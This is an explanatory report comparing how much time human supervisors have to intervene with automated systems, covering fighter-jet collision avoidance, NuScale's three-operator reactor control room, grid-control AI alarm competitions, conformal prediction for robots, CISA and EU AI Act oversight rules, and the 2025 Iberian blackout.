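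Many aircraft still lack the system. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls and need new wiring and a special computer to use it. FlightGlobal reported that installation might not finish until 2028, while Taiwan's defence minister was aiming for the end of 2027. The F-35 received the system in 2019. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two more aircraft types.

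### Standards and learned controllers

Commercial aviation rules require proof that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show this for a large neural network. Run-time assurance may get around this problem, because engineers need to prove only that the monitor, the switch and the backup work. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for this approach in unmanned aircraft, F3269, which is based on the Simplex architecture. A second version also allows for safety filters.

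The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that outside researchers use over the internet, already applies the idea to unchecked code. Users submit programs to control a group of small robots, and a safety filter changes the programs' commands just enough to prevent collisions. A small team can therefore open the laboratory to many users without inspecting each program. The conditions are favourable because the arena measures only 12 by 14 feet and a motion-capture system tracks every robot.

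Filters can also protect a machine while it learns by trial and error. A filter blocks dangerous actions as long as its model is correct, whereas the usual alternative, penalizing those actions during training, only makes them less likely. But a controller trained behind a filter might learn to rely on it, much as the operators Bainbridge describes lose their skills when automation does the work. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace it.

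A learned driving system is a harder problem because the braking proof assumes the distance to the obstacle is known. Auto GCAS gets the equivalent from a terrain map and navigation data, but a car has to detect pedestrians and other vehicles with its sensors. If the filter relies on the same faulty perception as the driving software, it will miss the same pedestrians. Even with perfect sensors, a filter designed only to avoid collisions could have let the Austin robotaxi pass the school bus, unless its constraints also included the duty to stop.

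## One control room for twelve reactors: the NuScale case

In May 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted a plan for three licensed operators to run a power station with up to twelve nuclear reactors. NuScale Power, the Oregon company that designed the reactors, had argued that they could cool themselves for so long after an accident that operators would seldom need to hurry. A NuScale crew would have three days before it had to respond to any accident the plant is formally designed to withstand, compared with the second and a half or so that an F-16 pilot has left to recover when Auto GCAS intervenes.

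### Rules written for one or two reactors

American rules require a licensed operator at the controls for each fueled reactor, which would mean twelve operators at a full NuScale station. The rules' table of minimum crews doesn't cover more than two reactors in one control room. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from a panel that advises the NRC, a footnote suggests six operators for three reactors that share a control room. That is two operators per reactor, while NuScale plans one for every four reactors.

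NuScale began more cautiously, proposing a crew of six in 2015, with three reactor operators and three senior reactor operators, whose licence lets them direct the others. One of the seniors was the shift technical advisor, an engineering role the NRC introduced after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. NRC staff accepted this crew in *Human Factors Engineering*. NuScale then cut it to one reactor operator and two seniors, with no separate adviser. NuScale (2021) sets out the case for the smaller crew and reprints the NRC's evaluation of it.

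Only two of the three must be in the control room, one of them a senior operator, and the third may be elsewhere on the site. The crew may also be one person short for up to two hours after an unexpected absence. Refuelling requires an additional senior operator. Two people must stay in the room whenever any reactor contains fuel, so the plan does not allow remote or unattended operation.

To justify dropping the adviser, NuScale reviewed the position's tasks and found 27 that still mattered. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already shared, eight concerned the emergency plan and two were administrative. The supervisor can probably take on these tasks. It is harder to replace a person with no other duties who may notice a mistake the rest of the crew has missed. The second senior operator is supposed to provide this independent view but is also one of the two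 reactor operators.

### How long the reactors can wait

A reactor produces heat even after it shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. NuScale's modules, as it calls the reactors, share a pool of water, and their safety systems are passive, which means they cool the fuel without pumps or an operator. The grace period lasts until the decay heat has used up the water's capacity to absorb it. In the simplest version of the calculation, engineers find the time T at which

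∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt = mL.

Here P(t) is the decay heat at time t after shutdown, m is the mass of water that can boil away before the fuel is in danger, and L is the energy needed to boil one kilogram, about 2.26 megajoules.

A reactor that produces 160 megawatts of heat can generate about 50 megawatts of electricity, the output of each module in NuScale's original design. Over the first three days after shutdown, its decay heat averages roughly half a percent of full power, or 0.8 megawatts. That adds up to about 207 gigajoules, enough to boil away 92 tonnes of water. A large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would boil away about 1,700 tonnes. These figures are illustrative, and a real safety analysis must also show that the heat reaches the water even when equipment fails.

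NuScale's analysis does not rely on (or "credit", in regulators' terms) operator action to keep the plant safe in any design basis event, meaning an accident the plant must be able to withstand. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards says the plant needs no intervention for 72 hours.

Many reactor designs follow a convention that operators need not act in the first 30 minutes of an accident. That gives them time to work out what has happened, but the people already on duty must then take any necessary action, whereas three days is long enough to bring in other staff.

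The difference is greatest when one event affects every module. Suppose each of the twelve needs 15 minutes of an operator's time. If all the work must be finished within 30 minutes, the plant needs six operators. If it can take 72 hours, one operator is enough, since the work takes three hours in total. Correlated demand, which left Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco, is therefore a much smaller problem for a plant that can safely wait.

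### Two actions that cannot wait three days

The grace period is much shorter if several safety systems fail at once. NuScale's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely severe accidents are, relies on two operator actions in such cases. In the trials, crews had to add water to a module to protect its core.

The documents give different time limits. NuScale's description of its first trials gives about 90 minutes from the start of the accident, while its table of results gives 56. The NRC gives about 30 minutes as the shortest limit for the two actions. Some of the difference may depend on when the clock starts, since the task analysis counts from the start of the task rather than the start of the accident. NuScale required crews to use no more than 75% of the available time, and they met that standard easily against the 56-minute limit.

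| Crew | Operators | Time to add water | Share of 56 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first crew | 6 | 12 minutes | 21% |
| 2016, second crew | 6 | 14 minutes | 25% |
| 2019, first crew | 3 | 10 minutes | 18% |
| 2019, second crew | 3 | 15 minutes | 27% |

Even with a 30-minute limit, the slowest crew would have used only half the time. Halving the crew also made no clear difference. The 2019 times come from a rehearsal that reused the 2016 scenarios. NuScale had not secured the scenario files, so the operators could have read them beforehand, but both the company and the NRC thought this unlikely.

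These results are for one module. If adding water took 15 minutes per module, one operator could do it for three modules within 56 minutes, and three operators could do it for nine. If all twelve needed water at the same time, the crew would not reach the last three in time. This estimate is crude, because operators might work faster after the first module. The accident would also require several safety systems to fail on every module, and its probability depends on whether those failures are independent. The advisory committee expects to check the independence of each module's protection system when a company applies to build or run a plant.

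### Choosing the hardest conditions

NuScale based its first estimate of crew size on a task analysis. Its engineers listed what the plant had to do, divided the work between people and machines, and broke the human share into tasks. For each task they recorded details such as the time and knowledge required. They also visited a Canadian plant that runs four reactors from one control room. When the NRC audited the analysis in May 2017, some entries were incomplete, although NuScale said it had finished those needed for its first staffing trials. By June 2018 every entry the auditors sampled was complete.

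The company then used the analysis to design difficult simulator scenarios that combined severe accidents, trouble in several modules and failures of automation. For the 2019 trials, a computer drew the initial events at random from a list of high-workload tasks, which made it harder for the company to favour its own design.

NuScale first wrote that the workload in its scenarios "bounds" what operators could expect, meaning that the workload would never be higher. After the NRC questioned this, the company claimed only that the scenarios represented the highest workloads operators might face. The correction matters because a few scenarios can't prove that no harder combination exists.

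### What the crews did

The first staffing trials took place over two weeks in August 2016, and NRC staff watched one of those weeks. Two six-person crews each worked through three scenarios. When the power of a single module rose in one event, the operators noticed within seconds of the change appearing on their displays. A broader validation of the control room followed, with three crews and 12 scenarios, according to NuScale (2020).

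In May 2019 NuScale tested two crews of three on three new scenarios. All six operators had taken part in the broader validation, for which they received 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator. They had another 30 hours of simulator practice before the new trials. Only three of the 20 events in the trials had also appeared in that practice.

In the first scenario, a module leaked coolant and the crew tried to replace the coolant, but NuScale had designed the scenario so that the fuel would be damaged whatever they did. The second combined a serious accident in one module with problems in another. In the third, one event affected all twelve modules, and the crew had to shut them down by hand. The crew was under no time pressure but had many steps to complete.

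The crews finished every task that had a time limit. One crew left an administrative task undone to deal with a disturbance, which the NRC considered the right priority. Operators also rated their workload from 0 to 100 on a NASA questionnaire that covers demands such as effort and frustration.

| Position | Average workload | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15–28 |
| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10–15 |
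| Control room supervisor | 18 | 11–25 |

The highest individual score was 80, which a supervisor gave for frustration in the scenario the crew could not win. Scores on questionnaires about the state of the plant ranged from 90% to 100% and averaged 97%, so the operators seem to have understood what was happening even when they could not prevent it.

The trials also revealed faults in the displays and procedures, though NuScale classed none as a nuclear safety concern that would require a retest. After the broader validation, NuScale corrected problems, adopted some of the operators' suggestions and updated the simulator before the 2019 trials. Because such changes make the final control room different from the one the crews tested, the NRC conducted an audit to check that they did not undermine the earlier results.

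### The conditions behind the number three

The NRC accepted three operators only for a plant that meets certain conditions. The plant's safety analysis must not rely on operator action in design basis events. The plant may have no more than two important human actions, and a single operator must be able to easily recognize when each is needed and carry it out from the control room. The displays must show trends for every module and link alarms directly to their response procedures. Operator training must cover specified subjects, including how to limit damage to a reactor core.

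NuScale did not list automation among these features, explaining that it mainly helps the plant produce electricity efficiently and has little effect on safety. In an emergency, the crew would concentrate on the affected modules anyway. This supports the view that the small crew depends more on slow, passive cooling than on automation.

The trials also assumed help from people outside the three-person crew. A separate team handles refuelling, a work control centre handles some routine work, and another employee talks to outside agencies in an emergency. The crew has no firefighting or medical duties. NRC staff who watched recordings of the 2019 trials noticed that the supervisor was sometimes heavily occupied with telephone calls. They had NuScale write its staffing assumptions into the report, and any plant that departs from them must assess the effect on workload.

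### What the simulator could not show

Six operators are a very small sample, and three of them were NuScale employees. All six trials in 2019 succeeded, but even if they had been independent and typical of real emergencies, that result would show only that a crew fails less than about 39% of the time, with 95% confidence. The trials were not fully independent, because each crew completed three. They are better evidence that crews can do the job than that crews will do it reliably, so the safety case has to rest mostly on the reactor's physics.

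The operators also knew they were being tested and were ready for trouble, whereas a real crew may spend years watching twelve modules that rarely need intervention. Bainbridge's warning about vigilance and fading skills applies directly to such a crew, and low workload scores don't show that it would stay alert or keep its skills. The long grace period reduces part of this risk, because a crew that takes an hour to notice a design basis event still has 71 hours left.

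All three operators stayed in the control room throughout the 2019 trials, although the plan allows one to be elsewhere. NuScale argued that calling someone back would mainly test communications, which it had already tested. The NRC accepted this because one person can perform either of the important actions. That seems reasonable for a problem in one module, but less so for problems in several modules at once, when a third operator would be most useful.

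The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the crew of three but warned that operators might become over-confident in the computerized displays. It wanted training to include partial failures of the displays as well as complete ones. Partial failures can be more dangerous because a plausible but wrong reading is harder to notice than a blank screen and may lead the crew to treat the wrong problem. The committee also recommended adding an independent engineer to the crew during the first start-up and the rise to full power, until operators had gained experience with several modules.

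### A larger reactor and no operating plant

NuScale has since changed the design. The NRC's 2025 approval covers the US460, a station with six modules of 77 megawatts each instead of twelve of 50. Operators should have less to monitor with fewer modules, but each module produces about 54% more power and therefore more decay heat, so the same amount of water would cool it for less time. The NRC had anticipated an increase in power when it reviewed the staffing plan. If the more powerful modules needed additional operator actions, the plan's conditions would no longer hold and the company would have to reassess the crew.

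NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval* includes the three-operator report, so the smaller crew is the one available for the new design. Even with the approval, a company that wants to use this crew must request an exemption from the ordinary staffing rules and show that its plant meets the conditions.

In its evaluation of the US460, the NRC found that the control room's human-factors design was not yet complete and based its approval on the quality of the design process. NuScale's *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) describes how the company intends to test the design. No NuScale plant is operating yet, so nobody has seen how a crew of three performs on an ordinary night shift.

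## AI agents that ration a grid operator's attention

In 2021, engineers from the French grid operator RTE and several research institutes held a competition for software agents that run an electricity grid and warn a person when they expect to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot et al., 2021) describes the rules and results. A NuScale crew can wait three days after most accidents, but an overloaded power line in the competition disconnects after about 15 minutes, so a warning is useful only if it comes before the grid is in serious trouble.

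Grid operators have to keep the power on each line below the limit at which it overheats. Suppose three identical lines carry 180 megawatts to a city, 60 each, and each can carry 80. If a storm disconnects one, the other two carry 90 each. Unless someone reduces their load in time, one will disconnect automatically, and the last line will have to carry all 180 and will disconnect too.

The operator has two main remedies, redispatch and switching. Redispatch, which is expensive, changes how much each power station produces. If a distant station produces 20 megawatts less and one in the city produces 20 more, both remaining lines return to 80. Switching reroutes the power by connecting or disconnecting lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation. It costs very little, but its effects are hard to predict, and the competition's grid had more than 70,000 possible actions.

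The event was part of the "Learning to run a power network" (L2RPN) series. A team from the technology company Baidu with no power systems specialists had won an earlier round, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a review by the organizers. The organizers still expected AI to assist operators rather than replace them, so the next round tested whether agents called for help at the right times.

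### The attention budget

Each alarm costs one unit of an attention budget, which represents the operator's limited time. The budget b grows by 1.5 units a day while the agent is silent, up to a maximum of 3:

b(t + 1) = b(t) − 1 after an alarm,
b(t + 1) = min(3, b(t) + 1.5/288) otherwise.

Here t counts five-minute steps, 288 to a day. An agent with less than one unit cannot send an alarm. It can send three alarms in quick succession but must then wait 16 hours to send another. The budget discourages false alarms but does not reward the agent for sending none, because an operator who never hears from the agent may lose track of the grid.

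Every alarm also names one of three areas where the agent expects trouble. Marot and colleagues judged that an operator would ideally have 35 minutes to study the problem. They counted an alarm as useful if it came more than 10 minutes and at most an hour before the failure. A useful alarm m minutes before the failure scores

100 × F × (1 − ((35 − m)/25)²),

where F is 1 if the agent names the right area and about two-thirds if it doesn't. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but its reported scores fit this version.) A week without a blackout scores 100, and a blackout without a useful alarm scores −200. This alarm score makes up 30% of the total, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

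Suppose the grid fails at 18:00.

| Time of alarm | Minutes before failure | Score, right area | Score, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:45 | 75 | −200 | −200 |
| 17:25 | 35 | 100 | 67 |
| 17:40 | 20 | 64 | 43 |
| 17:50 | 10 | −200 | −200 |

If the agent had only one unit of budget left, the early alarm also prevents it from sending the alarm that would have helped, because by 17:25 it has recovered just 0.04 units. Something similar happened in one test, where the second-placed agent sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout and then ran out of budget.

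### How the best agents performed

About 100 people took part. The organizers tested the agents on 24 simulated weeks, each of which ended early if any customer lost power. An opposing program disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. The agents could simulate an action before taking it, but could not see future demand or the next attack.

| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
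| Weeks without a blackout | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a useful alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with less than one unit of budget | 1.5% | 10% |
| Average alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |

The winning agent searched for sequences of up to four actions that would relieve an overload, and sent an alarm only if it found none. The runner-up relied more on fixed rules and reacted to overloads more readily, which used up its budget faster. The fifth-place agent had a negative alarm score.

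The alarms predicted when failures would happen better than chance. The winning agent gave useful warning of five out of eight blackouts while sending 0.63 alarms a day. The same number of alarms sent at random would have covered only about 2% of possible failure times. The agents were much worse at locating the trouble. The reported scores imply that only one of the nine useful alarms from the top two agents named the right area, while guessing would have got about three right.

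### What an alarm guarantees

An alarm in this competition does not guarantee anything about a particular failure. The winner's warning rate is based on only eight blackouts, so it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 91%.

Most alarms did not precede a blackout. At its average rate, the winning agent would have sent about 83 alarms over the 132 days it ran the grid, or about 17 for each blackout it usefully predicted. Some of the others may have been justified by a real danger that the agent then averted. But an operator who had answered many alarms without seeing a blackout might reasonably respond more slowly to the next one.

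The competition used a budget to represent the operator's attention and involved no human operator. The simulated grid failed even when the warning came at the ideal time. The competition therefore tested whether an agent could give an operator 35 minutes' warning, but not whether an operator could prevent the failure in that time.

The organizers also found that it was harder to design alarms for more capable agents. Their first, simple rule sent an alarm when one line was out and another was overloaded. When the agent took no action, this rule gave successful alarms in 14 of 24 tests. When the agent tried to correct problems, the rule succeeded in only 10, because it could not identify the overloads that the agent would resolve and wasted its alarm budget on them. Adding a simulation of further line losses raised the figures to 21 and 13.

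### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when to ask for help. It uses a model's confidence in several options to narrow them to a set that is guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that take instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave". A language model proposes four actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives its confidence in each of the five. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. If only one remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

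To set the threshold, engineers collect N calibration cases in which they know the right answer, and record the model's confidence in that answer each time. If they will accept a miss rate of ε, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these confidences, where

k = (N + 1) × ε, rounded down.

Suppose there are 19 cases and the acceptable miss rate is 15%, so k is 20 × 0.15 = 3. If the lowest confidences in the right answer were 0.08, 0.15, 0.22 and 0.31, the threshold is the third lowest, 0.22. A robot that gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one keeps both, since both are above the threshold, and asks. If it gives 0.90 to the plastic bowl, it keeps only that one and goes ahead.

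The guarantee comes from ranking cases by the model's confidence in the right answer. If a new case comes from the same conditions as the 19 old ones, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The robot misses the right answer only if the new case is among the lowest three, which has a probability of 3/20, or 15%. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its confidence is poorly calibrated.

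That 15% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn, and an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 cases and calibrated for a lower miss rate, about 11% for a 15% target, so that the target is met for 99% of such sets. Labelling 400 cases took them an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for multi-step tasks. For these they calibrated on whole sequences, because a robot that is right 85% of the time at each of five independent steps completes only 44% of its tasks.

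In 50 trials, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences. It succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it could not ask for help. It asked at least once in 92% of trials. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution. It also assumes that the person always answers correctly, but the Austin robotaxi's remote agent did not always do so.

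The grid competition limits the number of alarms but not the number of missed failures. Conformal prediction limits misses instead, so the number of questions can rise. With one weaker language model, the kitchen robot still met its target in planning but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%. A team supervising many machines needs both limits, because it can run out of free supervisors even if every machine asks at the right time.

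Strict targets also require a lot of data. In the formula, k must be at least 1, so a miss rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration cases. With fewer, the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. An alarm that must catch 99.9% of blackouts would need records of at least 999 blackouts under present conditions, which no operator has. Engineers could simulate blackouts, but the guarantee would then cover only simulated ones.

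### When conditions change

The argument about ranks fails if the new case comes from different conditions. Suppose the robot moves to another kitchen, where the model gives the right action a confidence below 0.22 in 40% of cases instead of 15%. The robot's set of options then omits the right action 40% of the time, while its designers still quote 15%. The robot may not ask more questions, because a model that is confidently wrong leaves only the wrong action in the set.

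Later research has mainly addressed this weakness. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, writes that the guarantees "collapse" when conditions change. The paper proposes measuring a variable that explains the change, such as traffic density, and generating artificial calibration data to match. This should help a grid operator with changes that engineers can name and measure, such as wind or temperature, but not with a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

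*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) reports that changing a language model's settings after calibration can break the guarantee, even when the tasks stay the same. An operator would therefore have to recalibrate after changing the settings as well as after moving the robot. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a separate model to recognize when a robot needs help. Its tests include unfamiliar objects and positions, where the conformal methods used for comparison no longer have a formal guarantee.

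### Advice and direct control today

The grid competitions have continued. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes a round on carbon neutrality, and *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) uses a newer benchmark. In these simulations the agents act directly on the grid, but in real control rooms AI mostly gives advice.

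GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a transmission grid control room, offers operators several plans for relieving congestion. People choose a plan and carry it out, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), which describes such tools as still in their infancy. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that GAIA, a language-model assistant for grid dispatchers, also leaves final decisions to people. An assistant in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) already produced switching proposals in under three seconds, after which the operator confirmed one, so speed is not the main obstacle.

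Researchers have given language models more freedom in simulation. In an example from *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), an agent disconnects a line and finds that the voltage at two points has risen to 7% and 9% above normal, exceeding the 5% limit. It lowers the settings of some generators, recalculates and finds no violations. Other agents work on planning instead of live operation. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) proposes assistants for grid studies and for training operators. *Grid-Mind* (2026) assesses requests to connect to the grid, and is meant to refer a case to a person when a calculation fails or data are missing. It chose the right software tool in 84% of 50 test cases, which would be poor for live control but may be acceptable for a study that an engineer reviews.

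Direct control by AI exists at a smaller scale. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) reports that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state. Waterworks and cooling plants use controllers of this general type, but the document does not give the number that run AI. It describes language models as being used mainly in business networks, away from the equipment.

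### The CISA guidance

In December 2025, CISA, the American cybersecurity and infrastructure security agency, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment. It did so with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries.

CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where AI changes control logic, they recommend intervention points triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes in the system's state. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They also advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to keep staff practised in manual work.

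The guidance is unusually direct in telling operators to find out how often an AI system gives false alarms and misses real problems, and to compare the number of false alarms with the number of true ones. That comparison would have revealed the 17 alarms for each usefully predicted blackout. But the guidance sets no acceptable level for either error. Its only performance figures, such as a 25% cut in downtime, are targets for a fictional generator-maintenance project, and even that project requires only that false alarms be "rare". The guidance is also voluntary.

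### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 is binding law, but it will not apply to critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date from 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, the article will apply from 2 August 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to override it or stop it in a safe state, and must stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. A stop button alone would not be enough for an agent that runs a grid, because the grid keeps operating after the agent stops and someone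 else must take over.

The article requires measures proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy, but sets no response time, error rate or supervision ratio. Its only numerical requirement is that at least two people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Many infrastructure tools will fall outside the article. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* summarizes them, an AI system in this category is high-risk only if it is a safety component, it serves a listed sector such as road traffic, water or electricity, and its user is a designated critical entity. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

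The examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* exclude from the high-risk category a system that only warns a grid control centre of a coming outage. The Commission reasons that the warning is one precaution among several and that a false one causes no outage. This overlooks missed warnings. Operators who depend on the system may assume the grid is safe when it gives no warning, which is the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about. The Commission also lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability, but excludes one whose findings a human operator checks. The competition's alarms would probably be exempt on their own, while an agent that switched lines to protect the grid would more likely be covered.

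Measurable requirements could still come from technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to finish them, and that a company following a published standard will be presumed to comply. Much will depend on what companies must prove to meet those standards. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly trials of whether oversight works. Measuring how often operators save the grid in the 35 minutes after an alarm would require a trial with real operators, because a checklist could confirm only that a grid agent has an alarm and a stop button.

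## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed 27 seconds after the first large group of generators disconnected. More than 50 million people lost power, some for as long as 16 hours. Grid operators had several useful ways to intervene that morning, but almost none once the generators began to disconnect at 12:32:57 p.m.

The automation involved in the blackout was conventional, such as relays that disconnect equipment at a set voltage, and no AI system caused the failure. Investigators have timed the events to the second, so it is possible to tell when people could still have acted and when only automatic devices could.

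An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, carried out the fullest inquiry. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists 49 panel members from grid operators and regulators, led by engineers from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout did not affect. The panel published the facts in October 2025 and its findings on the causes in March 2026.

### Voltage, frequency and load shedding

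Grid operators must keep frequency and voltage within limits. Frequency is the rate at which alternating current repeats its cycle, 50 times a second in Europe. It is nearly the same across a connected grid, and it falls when customers use more power than the generators supply. Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives the current. It varies from place to place, so operators must control it locally.

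Grid operators control voltage through reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it. When the voltage is too high, operators can connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Some generators automatically adjust how much they absorb.

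In an oscillation, groups of generators repeatedly speed up and slow down against one another. If the oscillation grows, it can split a grid into disconnected parts.

Load shedding is a last defence against falling frequency. Relays disconnect blocks of customers in stages as the frequency drops below set thresholds, until the remaining demand matches the supply. The relays act without human approval because there would be no time to get it.

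### The half hour before

Voltage in Spain had been fluctuating since about 10:30 a.m. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarizes the final report, describes two oscillations that followed. The first, from 12:03 to 12:08 p.m., mainly affected Spain and Portugal and had a cycle of about 1.6 seconds. The second, from 12:19 to 12:22 p.m., had a cycle of five seconds and involved much of the European grid.

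Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol by reducing exports from Spain to France, switching lines back into service and setting the direct-current link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. These measures damped the oscillations but also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage.

The oscillations had also caused spells of low voltage, during which operators disconnected shunt reactors. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. The rest was available, but people had to connect it by hand.

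*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, counts more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the blackout. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors and connected five lines. Software that checks whether a grid is secure typically runs every 5 to 15 minutes, so its latest results may be out of date after a burst of switching. EPRI notes that the public reports contain no information on which of these tools the Spanish operators had or how well they worked.

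### Twenty-seven seconds

By 12:32 the oscillations had died down. The voltage on the main 400-kilovolt grid had settled below 420 kilovolts, the upper limit in most of Europe, but then began to rise again.

| Time | Event | Seconds after the first large trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points | −57 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects 355 megawatts of generation | 0 |
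| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 megawatts | 19 |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect, 928 megawatts | 20 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops and the grid collapses | 27 |

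According to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout*, the Spanish government's report puts the final loss of voltage at 12:33:30, which would mean the collapse lasted 33 seconds.

The cascade fed itself because of how renewable plants handled reactive power. Spanish rules required them to run at a fixed power factor, meaning that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage:

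Q = P × tan(arccos f).

Here P is the plant's output in megawatts, Q is the reactive power it absorbs in megavars, and f is the power factor, which EPRI puts between 0.98 and 1. At 0.98, a plant producing 500 megawatts absorbs about 102 megavars. If it stops producing, it absorbs no reactive power, and the voltage nearby rises.

Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in the minute before the first large trip. The three trips then removed another 2,010 megawatts. If all those plants had been running at a power factor of 0.98, the trips alone would have removed about 408 megavars of reactive power absorption from the grid. Each loss pushed the voltage up and made further disconnections more likely. Plants that controlled voltage directly would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

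The first trip would have been hard for an operator to predict. Gouverneur's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's factual report, gives the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer as 417.9 kilovolts, which was within limits. EPRI thinks the voltage on the main grid was probably rising too fast for the equipment behind the connection to correct for, so the voltage there became too high. Transformers that automatically correct such changes typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before their first adjustment.

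Small solar installations were even harder to monitor, and operators could neither see nor control most of them. Some rooftop systems disconnected as the voltage rose, so the homes beneath them drew more power from the grid.

### How long a person would have needed

The Iberian grid lost synchronism with the rest of Europe only three seconds after the Badajoz trip. The merging model allows a supervisor more time than that just to take control of a car. A grid operator would have had to notice the voltage rise, distinguish it from the morning's earlier fluctuations, choose which shunt reactors to connect and switch them in. Such a sequence can take minutes, as it did for NuScale's crews in the simulator.

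Even counting from 12:32:00, a person would have had only 84 seconds before the collapse. Security software that updates every five minutes would have had a 28% chance of producing a new result in that time.

The grace period depends on how far the voltage can rise before plants disconnect, and how fast it rises:

grace period = voltage margin / rate of rise.

Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. EPRI describes a rise of about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes on 22 April, six days before the blackout, and faster changes of more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds. The table rounds these rates to 10 and 30 kilovolts a minute.

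| Starting voltage | Plants disconnect at | Time at 10 kV a minute | Time at 30 kV a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 435 kV | 435 kV | None | None |
| 435 kV | 440 kV | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 420 kV | 435 kV | 90 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 420 kV | 440 kV | 2 minutes | 40 seconds |

The panel recommends that Spain keep to the European limit of 420 kilovolts. The extra margin would probably give automatic devices enough time to act, but would rarely give people enough. The margins on 28 April were also smaller than the rules implied, because the protection at some plants was set to disconnect them too early.

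### What people could still have done

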